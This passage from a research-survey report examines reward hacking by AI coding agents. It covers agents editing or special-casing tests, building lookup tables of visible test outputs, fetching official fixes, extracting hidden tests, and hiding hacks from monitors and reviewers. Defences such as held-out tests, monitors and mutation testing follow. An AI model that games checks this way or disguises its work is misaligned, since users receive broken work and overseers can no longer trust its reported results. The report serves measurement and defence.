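| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
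| Changing the tests or their expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the runs that looked for the fix outside the project passed more often than average. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked network access where tasks didn't need it. It concludes that these precautions made the other behaviours less useful. That is plausible, but the model may also have been more likely to show these behaviours on harder tasks, where it would have failed more often anyway.

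A retrieved solution can be correct. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench* that consulting existing work is often appropriate and becomes cheating only when the user expects independent work. A company that wants a bug fixed may be happy to get the official fix. In a benchmark or a training run, the same pass is misleading because it is little evidence of whether the model can fix bugs.

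### SpecBench: single features and combined features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests can overstate a program's quality. The researchers asked agents to build 30 programs from written specifications. These ranged from a JSON parser, which took about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

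Each task has visible tests, 59 on average, that the agent can run while it works. Each of these tests covers a single feature. The researchers then score the finished program on held-out tests, 93 on average, that combine the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. If v is the share of visible tests that the program passes and h is the share of held-out tests, the reward hacking gap is:

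Δ = v − h

The held-out tests distinguished the agents better than the visible tests, because the agents passed nearly all the visible ones. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and held-out pass rates under three search procedures. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have larger gaps, but even the strongest models had some gap.

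The gap also grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the value that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. At that rate, the 90th percentile would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the JSON parser. However, size explained only 21% of the variation, so it is a rough guide.

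Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out test scores, and the worst gaps often grew. In one run, for example, Codex had to write a C compiler, and at one point it had a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs, and wrote a 2,900-line program that looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. The search procedure, AIDE, ranked programs by their visible score, so it kept the lookup table.

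Adding visible tests that combine features reduced the gap on the SQL database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed it on several others. The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests. Each is worth about nine points, so the improvement amounts to roughly three tests.

### How much of the gap is ordinary incompetence

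A program can pass simple tests and fail complicated ones just because the agent that wrote it wasn't good enough, so calling all of this reward hacking is questionable. Zhao and colleagues inspected some of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from edge cases or from features that didn't work together. In the database task, for example, agents often wrote separate code for joining and grouping. Each worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added.

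A simple calculation gives a large gap with no cheating at all. Suppose the agent repairs every fault that the visible tests reveal, so it passes all of them. Each feature then works in 90% of the situations that those tests don't cover. If the failures are independent, a held-out test that combines three features passes with probability:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The gap is therefore 27 points. Larger programs have more features to combine, so this would also explain why the gap grows with size.

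Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs, which it compiled instead of rejecting. The compiler had been developed with a different set of tests, which included only valid programs. They count this as reward hacking too, but "incomplete testing" seems a better description, especially since nobody had optimised this compiler for SpecBench.

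An earlier experiment in the same paper used an even looser definition. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, and the researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the piece ran faster by itself but the whole training job did not. Of the results, 73.8% met this definition. But if a piece accounts for 1% of the job's running time, doubling its speed saves half a percent of the total, which ordinary variation in running times could easily hide.

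Incompetence and cheating are equally bad for someone deciding whether to accept a program, and held-out tests can detect both. The distinction matters more when choosing how to prevent them. For example, telling an agent not to cheat won't help if it missed the requirement that joining and grouping share columns.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered existing tests so that a correct program had to fail. In one version they changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, and in another they added an assertion that contradicted an existing one. This excludes most ordinary incompetence, because any pass shows that the agent departed from the specification. They told the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a test that was wrong.

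On 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory assertions. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 passed about half of the contradictory ones. The models cheated much less often on short programming problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one changed answer.

On the contradictory bug-fixing tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes, while GPT-5 and o3 also used special-casing and code that made the tests' comparisons succeed when they shouldn't. More capable models generally cheated more often on these tasks but had smaller gaps in SpecBench, which suggests that the two benchmarks mostly measure different things.

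A pass on an impossible task isn't always dishonest. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and added a comment explaining the change. It disobeyed the instruction to leave the tests alone, but it disclosed what it had done, and some users would have welcomed the correction. Phan and colleagues criticise the benchmark for this reason. They designed their own tasks to look possible, so that agents wouldn't treat the assignment as broken and try to repair it.

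The rates also apply only to situations where honest work can't pass, though these do occur outside experiments. The Qwen Team found a task whose test passed only if a message contained a spelling mistake that wasn't in the instructions, so an agent that spelled the message correctly would fail.

### Results for 2026 models

The closest figures for newer models come from two summaries of Anthropic's system cards, which report results on its own impossible coding tasks. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports a cheating rate of 45% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which fell to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7 when the models were instructed not to hack. *Reward Hacking* reports 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview without the instruction and 20% with it. All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each came from 40 attempts. If so, the drop from 45% to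 37.5% for Opus 4.6 is a difference of three attempts.

Phan and colleagues tested more recent agents on ten kinds of task, each with an opportunity to cheat. In the software-engineering tasks, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose history contains the official fix, and looking for that fix counts as cheating. Other tasks include locating a photograph, playing chess and proving a conjecture.

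| Agent | Software engineering | Average of all ten kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |

Several agents rarely or never looked for the official fix but often cheated on other kinds of task. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never cheated in software engineering but cheated in every creative-writing task. Developers may have trained their models to avoid well-known shortcuts in coding benchmarks, though the results don't establish this. A low cheating rate on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another, and an agent that never searches for a published fix might still special-case a visible test.

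Ordinary benchmarks usually give lower rates of unearned passes. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classed 12 of Claude Opus 4.7's 49 passes on SWE-bench Pro as unearned (24%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 38%). It found 3 unearned passes among Claude Opus 5's 67 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and none among GPT-6 Astra's 184 on MCP Atlas.

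### Training on a test that the code can fool

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring the same programs during reinforcement learning. The leaky evaluator ran the model's code inside the testing program that recorded the result, so the code could change the record. The strict evaluator ran the code separately from the program that compared its answers with the correct ones. Only the leaky evaluator affected the reward.

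The researchers trained four models on 1,461 hard competition problems: Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 14B, Gemma 3 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B. In one set of runs, the prompt described the evaluator's weaknesses. The leaky pass rate rose for all four models, while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Some prompts also forbade the models to use the weaknesses, which delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

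In another set of runs, the models learned about the weaknesses from synthetic documents in earlier training, and the prompt never mentioned hacking. The leaky pass rate again rose above the strict rate for every model. The experiment shows that a rising pass rate can coincide with almost no improvement at the task. It doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, because the models were fairly small and were deliberately taught about the weaknesses.

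Hu and colleagues based this design on MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in production training. They report that the study found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks can draw out hacks from what a model already knows about its testing environment, and that the model's reasoning was sometimes misaligned even when its final response appeared safe.

Cheating may start when honest improvement stalls. In the training runs of *Countdown-Code* (2026), it began around when the true success rate levelled off or fell. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models solving LeetCode programming problems could also rewrite the tests that determined their reward. Most of their early attempts to cheat failed because they wrote tests that their own code couldn't pass. They went back to solving the problems honestly, then returned to cheating with tests that their code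 could pass. A developer who looked only at the middle of training might have thought that the models had stopped cheating for good.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether first training a model to have a particular character would keep it from learning to hack. The model, gpt-oss-20b, still did when its later training rewarded hacking.

The Qwen Team had more success by monitoring the model's behaviour during training. The monitor recorded the commands, files and network requests in each run and compared them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix. A match reduced the reward. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent examined the latest runs and added any new shortcuts it found to the list.

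The next table gives the model's clean and overall pass rates on three versions of SWE-bench. A clean pass is one that did not trigger the monitor. The overall rate is the sum of the published rates for clean and flagged passes.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, trained without monitor | Clean passes, trained with monitor | All passes, trained without monitor | All passes, trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
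| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 50.4% |

On average, flagged passes fell from 28.6% of runs to 0.6%, and clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the overall pass rate fell on all three benchmarks, so anyone who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

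The same monitor provided both the penalty in training and the final measurement. If the model learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, passes obtained with that shortcut would appear in the table as clean. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but an independent check of a sample of clean passes would be better evidence.

### Hacks can spread through shared code

An agent can also pick up a hack from code it reads. Hu and colleagues took passing programs that one of their trained models had written for different tasks and gave several to other models as references. With three references from the Qwen model, 51.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's programs contained a confirmed hack, and with ten, 84.9% did. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 15.1% and 17.4%, and GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%.

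Repair loops make this worse. When GPT-5.5 failed its first attempt and received the test's error messages, it used a hack in 14.5% of cases with three references and 24.9% with ten. These percentages cover only tasks it failed at first, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they show that testing only first attempts can miss hacks used in later ones.

The researchers also worked out when a rare hack would become more common as agents pass code along a chain. Suppose each agent reads k passing programs from the one before it. Let θ be the probability that it adopts a hack when exactly one of those programs contains one, and let u be its success rate when none does. While hacks are rare, their share of passing programs is multiplied at each step by about:

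R = kθ/u

With five references, a 10% chance of adopting the hack and a 40% success rate, R is 1.25, so hacks spread. On an easier task with an 80% success rate, R would be about 0.63, and honest solutions would gradually replace the hacks. Any system that stores passing code for reuse faces the same risk, since one unnoticed hack could become a template.

### Which checks are easier to game

None of these experiments compares general-purpose checks with task-specific ones, so any comparison is partly inference. Form checks are probably the easiest to pass without doing the task. A copy of the sample submission can pass AutoKaggle's submission tests, and an empty file with the right name passes PyBench's website test. The agent doesn't need to understand the task, and the same trick works wherever the check applies. A form check would therefore be a very poor choice as the only reward in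 training.

In a repair loop, task-specific tests probably give an agent more reason to cheat than form checks do, because honest work usually passes form checks but fails task-specific tests more often. *ImpossibleBench* offers some evidence that failure encourages cheating. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback, the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the contradictory tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%.

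An agent can also memorise a visible task-specific test, as happened with the lookup-table compiler. Some tests make this easier than others. Given the bike-hire company's worked example, an agent could write code that returns 42 for that one hour and is wrong for every other hour. If a test required the share of predicted Titanic survivors to fall within a certain range, the agent could change predictions at random until it did.

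Properties tested on random inputs, such as how ten extra hires by visitors change the total, should be harder to game because the agent can't list the answers in advance. Computing the total correctly is probably the easiest way to pass. But random inputs only prevent memorising, and an agent that can edit the test could still change the property.

### Protected and held-out tests

The simplest protection is to keep the official tests outside the agent's workspace and restore them before scoring. In *ImpossibleBench*, giving the agent read-only tests preserved its performance on ordinary tasks and was especially effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. However, read-only tests did not stop agents from special-casing. Likewise, the strict evaluator in the training study blocked the known ways of changing the result, but the two Qwen models still passed some of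 its tests, mainly by hard-coding the answers.

Hiding the tests prevents this kind of memorisation. In *ImpossibleBench*, it reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but this doesn't show that the agents became more honest, partly because an agent can hardly match an arbitrary wrong answer it has never seen. Hiding the tests also reduced performance on the ordinary tasks, since the agents lost useful feedback.

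A good compromise is to let the agent repair its code with one set of tests and use a second set to decide whether to accept the result. Somebody has to write the second set, which should cover combinations and edge cases that the first leaves out. Its results have to stay hidden from the agent while it works, or the agent can overfit to them as it can to a validation score.

For data science, an easy held-out test is to run the agent's code on a different table. The person setting up the Titanic loop could keep back some rows, change the ages and delete a few more values, then check that the code fills the blanks with the new median. This catches code that hard-codes the original median of 28. The test requires the agent to submit its cleaning program as well as the finished table.

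Agents with internet access may find the answers even when the tests are protected. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When agents had internet access, a majority of nine model judges flagged cheating in 36% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini, even though the instructions forbade it. Blocking the network is an easy solution, but some tasks need network access.

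### Letting the agent report an impossible task

An agent that believes a test is wrong needs an alternative to cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared four instructions on short problems with contradictory tests. The loosest was to implement the function and pass all the tests without modifying them, while the strictest was to stop if a test was flawed and explain why. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest instruction to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. Strict instructions helped less on the bug-fixing tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

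The agents may have cheated partly because they couldn't stop. In the main experiment, the program kept returning failed tests until the agent had used up its turns. When agents could end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory bug-fixing tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Adding this option caused a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks, and a person would need time to read the requests.

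AutoKaggle could benefit from a similar option, which would let the agent report the blank cabin numbers as a possible false alarm instead of deleting the column.

General appeals to honesty are less dependable. Phan and colleagues added either "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit independent work. These additions could reduce cheating substantially but did not do so reliably, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with the reminder about independent work.

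### Reviewing the changes

A reviewer can start by listing every change to tests, expected outputs and test settings. An ordinary file comparison does this without a language model, and it would have exposed most of the cheating by Claude models in *ImpossibleBench*. Legitimate work sometimes requires new or updated tests, so the reviewer should examine these changes rather than reject them automatically.

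Special-casing is harder to find because it can look like normal code. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to identify cheating in records of complete runs. The models detected 86–89% of it on the short problems, but on the bug-fixing tasks Sonnet detected only 42–50% and Opus 57–65%. In one missed case, the task was to stop using outdated setting names, but the altered test required the program to prefer them. The agent followed the test and described this as "backward compatibility", and the monitoring model accepted the explanation.

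The agent's own reasoning can be just as misleading to a reviewer. When Hu and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents, the models' written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the hacks by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by Gemma and Llama.

Asking an agent to review its own work has had mixed results. Hu and colleagues found that it reduced hacking for every model they tested, though most still produced some hacks. In the earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a self-review after each apparent improvement reduced what they counted as hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% for GPU code, but increased it from 44.1% to 64.8% for a set of algorithm problems.

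Separate reviewers did better in the study by Hu and colleagues. They blocked most hacks, and several reduced the share of delivered hacks to nearly zero when the system sent their objections back to the agents. But the reviewers that let almost no hacks through also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they knew the code had passed the tests, so a reviewer should judge the code before learning the test result.

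## Measuring the checks and judging what a pass is worth

How far to trust a pass depends on how often the checks are wrong. The most direct way to measure this is to run them on outputs that a person has already judged.

### Planting faults in correct outputs

A person measuring the checks starts with outputs they have confirmed are correct, runs the checks and counts the false alarms. They then plant a realistic fault in a copy of each output, run the checks again and count the false passes.

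A short program can do this for a Titanic submission. Here `good` is a submission that someone has confirmed, and `accepts` returns true if a table passes every check:

```python
faults = {
    "last passenger missing": lambda t: t.iloc[:-1],
    "labels reversed": lambda t: t.assign(Survived=1 - t["Survived"]),
    "predictions shuffled": lambda t: t.assign(
        Survived=t["Survived"].sample(frac=1, random_state=0).to_numpy()),
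}

print("correct output accepted:", accepts(good))
for name, plant in faults.items():
    print(name, "accepted:", accepts(plant(good)))
```

Comparing the submission with the sample file catches only the missing passenger. Adding a requirement that 25–50% of the passengers be predicted to survive also catches the reversed labels. The shuffled predictions still pass, because shuffling doesn't change the share of predicted survivors. This shows what kind of check to add, such as a requirement that the predicted survival rate be much higher for women than for men.

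The measured false-pass rate depends on which faults the person plants. Suppose the bike-hire company's checks catch every missing row but miss every forecast based on the wrong column. Testing them on nine copies with missing rows and one with the wrong column would give a false-pass rate of 10%. If the wrong column accounts for half of the agent's real mistakes, the true rate is 50%. The best faults to plant are therefore the agent's recorded past mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred.

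Planting a fault in the code and rerunning it is also more realistic than editing the finished table. One wrong join in a cleaning script can remove hundreds of passengers from the table, while someone editing it by hand will probably damage only a few cells.

Measuring false alarms requires correct outputs that differ from one another. One correct version of the cleaned Titanic table might omit the cabin column, and another might keep it with its blanks. Someone who runs the checks only on the version without the column won't discover that the checks reject the other one.

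A small experiment can only roughly estimate how often the checks pass faulty code. If they catch all of n planted faults, the true false-pass rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Catching 30 out of 30 is therefore compatible with a false-pass rate of about 10%.

### Mutation testing

Software developers measure unit tests the same way, using mutation testing. A tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it detects the change. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines the mutation score as the proportion of mutants that the tests kill.

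The earlier unit test for filling missing ages, with the ages 20, 30 and 70, kills a mutant that uses the mean instead of the median. A test with the ages 20, 30 and 40 can't kill it, because the median and the mean are both 30. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, and no test can kill those, so even an excellent set of tests may score below 100%.

Most tools create mutants with fixed rules, which often fail to capture the variety of real faults. Language models can write more realistic ones. According to *Test vs Mutant* (2026), these mutants often break the same tests as the real faults they imitate.

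In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) used mutation testing in a study of 318 methods (small units of code) from Java projects, each with a real bug and a later fix. Eleven language models wrote tests for the buggy and the fixed version of each method, and two of the models did so both with and without extended reasoning. This produced 8,268 test suites with 101,123 tests.

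The number of tests was almost unrelated to the mutation score, with a correlation of 0.03. Models whose tests ran more of the code's branches tended to have higher mutation scores, with a correlation of 0.82. But among suites written by the same model, the correlation between coverage and mutation score was mostly below 0.2. Coverage can therefore help in choosing a model, but high coverage is not a reason to trust a particular suite.

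Zhao, Zhou and Cohen conclude that mutation scores can be informative when the original code is correct and the tests are meant to catch bugs that later changes introduce. The method doesn't work when the original code may already contain the bug, because mutation testing requires every test to pass on the original program and so would exclude the tests that expose the bug. A coding agent's code is often in doubt, so someone measuring its tests should plant the faults in a program that a person has confirmed is correct, not in the agent's latest draft.

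Changing the prompt may not improve the tests much. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared four prompts and ten model configurations on 100 Python classes. The choice of model had about 3.9 times as much effect on mutation scores as the choice of prompt, but it still explained only about 2% of the variation. Most of the variation came from other factors, probably including how hard each class was to test.

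### From error rates to the value of a pass

Suppose 60% of an agent's outputs are correct, and the checks accept 95% of the correct outputs and 40% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 outputs, 57 of the 60 correct ones and 16 of the 40 flawed ones pass. So 73 outputs pass, and 57 of them, or 78%, are correct.

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If c is the share of outputs that are correct, a the share of correct outputs that the checks accept, and f the share of flawed outputs that they accept, the probability that a passing output is correct is:

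P(correct | pass) = ca / (ca + (1 − c)f)

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Outputs that are correct | Correct outputs accepted | Flawed outputs accepted | Passing outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 40% | 78% |
| 60% | 100% | 40% | 79% |
| 60% | 95% | 10% | 93% |
| 90% | 95% | 40% | 96% |
| 20% | 95% | 40% | 37% |

Eliminating false alarms saves repair work but barely makes a pass more trustworthy. Catching more flawed outputs increases that trust far more. The last two rows use the same checks as the first, so the value of a pass also depends heavily on how good the agent is at the task. A team that trusts its checks on easy tasks should trust them less on hard ones.

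A rejection isn't certain either. In the original example, the checks reject 27 outputs, and three of them are correct.

### Passing patches that are wrong

Some recent measurements fit this calculation surprisingly well. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) examined 4,487 attempts by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models that had passed the tests of five software benchmarks. For each attempt, an agent listed the task's requirements, looked for ones the code might violate, and wrote tests for them. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and the attempt failed it. A second agent then confirmed that the task required the tested behaviour, without inferring requirements from the reference solution.

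This refuted 1,545 of the passing attempts, or 34.4%. In one, the code had to save compressed snapshots, but the benchmark's test only compared the sizes of two compressed files. The model passed the test by cutting off the end of one file to make it smaller, which left a file that no program could decompress.

The refuted share varied widely between benchmarks. The last column of the next table gives the number of refuted attempts divided by the number of flawed attempts, on the assumption that every attempt that failed the benchmark's own tests was flawed.

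| Benchmark | Attempts still correct after the audit | Passing attempts refuted | Flawed attempts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 8% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 53% | 18% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 36% | 29% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 26% | 44% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 16% | 54% | 23% |

On every benchmark, the tests let through about a quarter of the flawed attempts. A pass on SWE-bench Verified was still much more trustworthy than a pass on DeepSWE, because the agents were right more often on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE's harder tasks seem a better explanation for the 44% than poor tests, which were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of earlier benchmarks.

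The exact figures are open to dispute. SWE-Marathon contributed only 28 passing attempts from two tasks. Language models determined what each task required, and an attempt counted as refuted even if it failed in only one rare case. When more than half of the models ignored an unwritten requirement, Yao and colleagues blamed the task's description instead of the attempt. They acknowledge that this may also excuse models for ignoring a clear requirement.

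The study also suggests that planted faults cannot fully replace real ones. Yao and colleagues compared their method, TESTJACK, with SWE-ABS, which strengthens a benchmark's tests in advance, partly by making them reject mutants of the reference solution. On three of the benchmarks, SWE-ABS caught only 9.9% of the attempts that the full TESTJACK audit had refuted. A reduced version of TESTJACK, which audits a few attempts per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest, caught 72.4%. This comparison favours TESTJACK, because the full and reduced versions look for faults in the same way. The full audit had also refuted only about half of the attempts that SWE-ABS and the reduced version each rejected. Still, the result is a good reason to add faults from an agent's actual work to any set of planted ones.

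### Errors in tests written by experts

The values in the last column of that table are too low if some failed attempts were correct, and on SWE-bench Verified some probably were. The benchmark takes its tests from the original projects. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many bad tests survived this review.

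In the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

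OpenAI audited only problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests are more likely to end up in such a sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems the audit found make up about 16% of all 500, and the true share could be higher because the other 362 were not audited. The selection also made the audit better at finding false alarms than false passes. o3 would tend to pass a test weak enough to accept wrong code, so the problem would be less likely to enter the sample.

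Unfair tests also change what a pass measures. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On such tasks, a pass can be evidence that the model was trained on the answer.

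OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Unlike the first audit, this one screened every public task, using an automated filter that flagged 286 as possibly broken. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the estimate misses any broken tasks that the filter overlooked.

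This audit did look for weak tests, meaning tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents chose them in 4.1%. OpenAI also reports that models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses and memory could each explain some of those passes. OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation.

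Both audits suggest that checking a test against a reference solution is not enough to validate it. The original fix passed the test that imported `get_annotation`, but the test rejected other correct fixes. People who write task-specific checks for an agent can easily make the same mistake, since they usually have one solution in mind.

### How to count a pass obtained by cheating

Even with accurate tests, someone has to decide how to record a pass that the agent obtained by cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June when it was estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

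On some tasks, the model cheated. It hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent program. The estimate depended heavily on what it did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
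|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, but METR doesn't consider its figures robust whether it counts these attempts as failures, counts them as successes, or discards them. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

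When deciding whether to accept one output, a user should count cheating as a failure, because they need the work done. To judge what the agent can do, it is better to record cheating as a separate outcome and publish the result under each way of counting it. Recording only "pass" and "fail" would have hidden a 24-fold difference.

### How retries change the odds

The calculations so far cover a single attempt, but an agent in a repair loop keeps trying until an attempt passes. Suppose 30% of attempts are correct, all correct attempts pass, 20% of flawed attempts also pass, and attempts are independent.

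| Maximum attempts | Tasks with a correct output accepted | Tasks with a flawed output accepted | Tasks with nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| 2 | 47% | 22% | 31% |
| 5 | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| Unlimited | 68% | 32% | 0% |

As the limit on attempts rises, wrong acceptances increase from 14% of tasks to 32%, and correct acceptances rise in proportion. A pass therefore has a 68% chance of being correct at any limit. Allowing more attempts only turns visible failures into accepted outputs, about a third of which are wrong.

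That changes if the agent can't solve the task at all. Every attempt is then flawed, and the chance of a false pass within n attempts is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

This gives a 67% chance of a false pass within five attempts and 96% within 15, the most that AutoKaggle allows for one phase. With enough retries, the loop will almost always report success on a task the agent cannot do.

Real workloads mix both kinds of task. Suppose the agent gets 60% of its attempts right on half of the tasks and can never solve the other half. On average, 30% of first attempts are still correct, so the first row of the table stays the same. But the agent quickly finishes the tasks it can solve, and the ones still running are increasingly those it can't:

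| Attempt on which the output first passes | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 7% |

With unlimited attempts, the loop would accept a wrong output on 56% of tasks instead of 32%. Someone who sees only the final "all checks passed" can't tell whether the output passed on the first attempt or the fifth, so the loop should record the number of attempts.

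In practice, attempts are rarely independent. If the model misreads a task the same way every time, it may produce nearly the same output on every attempt. The checks will then return the same result each time, so making five attempts instead of one adds little to either the risk of a false pass or the chance of success.

Feedback can make later attempts better or worse than this calculation predicts. If an error message identifies the real fault, the next attempt is more likely to be correct, and a pass on the second attempt may be stronger evidence of correct code than a pass on the first. But the message also shows the agent what the checks measure. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can adapt to this feedback and pass every test without fully doing the task.

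Which effect is stronger depends on the agent and its checks, so it has to be measured. A reviewer could check a sample of outputs that passed on the first attempt and a sample that passed later, and compare the share of each that is correct.

### Finding out which check to fix

Planted faults can show that a set of checks is too strict or too lax before anyone uses it. Once the checks are in use, their results also give some evidence of which ones are bad. Chen and colleagues used this evidence to improve PrismaDV with their method SIFTA (Selective Informative Feedback for Task Adaptation).

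SIFTA compares the result of each constraint with what happened when the program ran on the same batch of data. There are four possible combinations:

| | The program succeeds | The program fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The constraint passes** | Inconclusive: the batch may have contained nothing for the constraint to catch | Ambiguous: the failure may come from a column that the constraint doesn't cover |
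| **The constraint fails** | A definite false alarm | Probably a real detection, but something else may have caused the failure |

A pass therefore reveals little about an individual constraint. A constraint that every table satisfies, such as one requiring ages to be below 1,000, would pass on good and bad batches alike. A failed constraint is more informative, so SIFTA measures failure precision, the share of a constraint's failures that coincide with a failure of the program:

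failure precision = batches where both fail / batches where the constraint fails

Suppose a constraint on the permitted locations in the travel company's email program fails on ten batches, but the program itself fails on only two of them. The location constraint's failure precision is 0.2. Another constraint, which requires an address for every completed booking, fails on five batches, and the program fails on all five. The address constraint's failure precision is 1, so the location constraint is the one to fix.

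SIFTA traces the constraints with the lowest failure precision back to the assumptions and lines of code they came from. A language model uses this information to propose new instructions for the parts of PrismaDV that write constraints. SIFTA discards the proposal if it lowers the average failure precision on a sample of the training data. Otherwise it scores the proposal on separate data and keeps the best version.

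Chen and colleagues tested the resulting instructions on batches and programs that SIFTA hadn't used, and compared them with instructions they had written by hand. The first two columns of figures give the published F1 scores. The last two show the change on the dataset about students and the average change on the other four.

| Tested on | Hand-written | SIFTA | Change, students | Average change, other four |
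|---|---|---|---|---|
| New batches | 67.7 | 72.8 | +16.8 | +3.7 |
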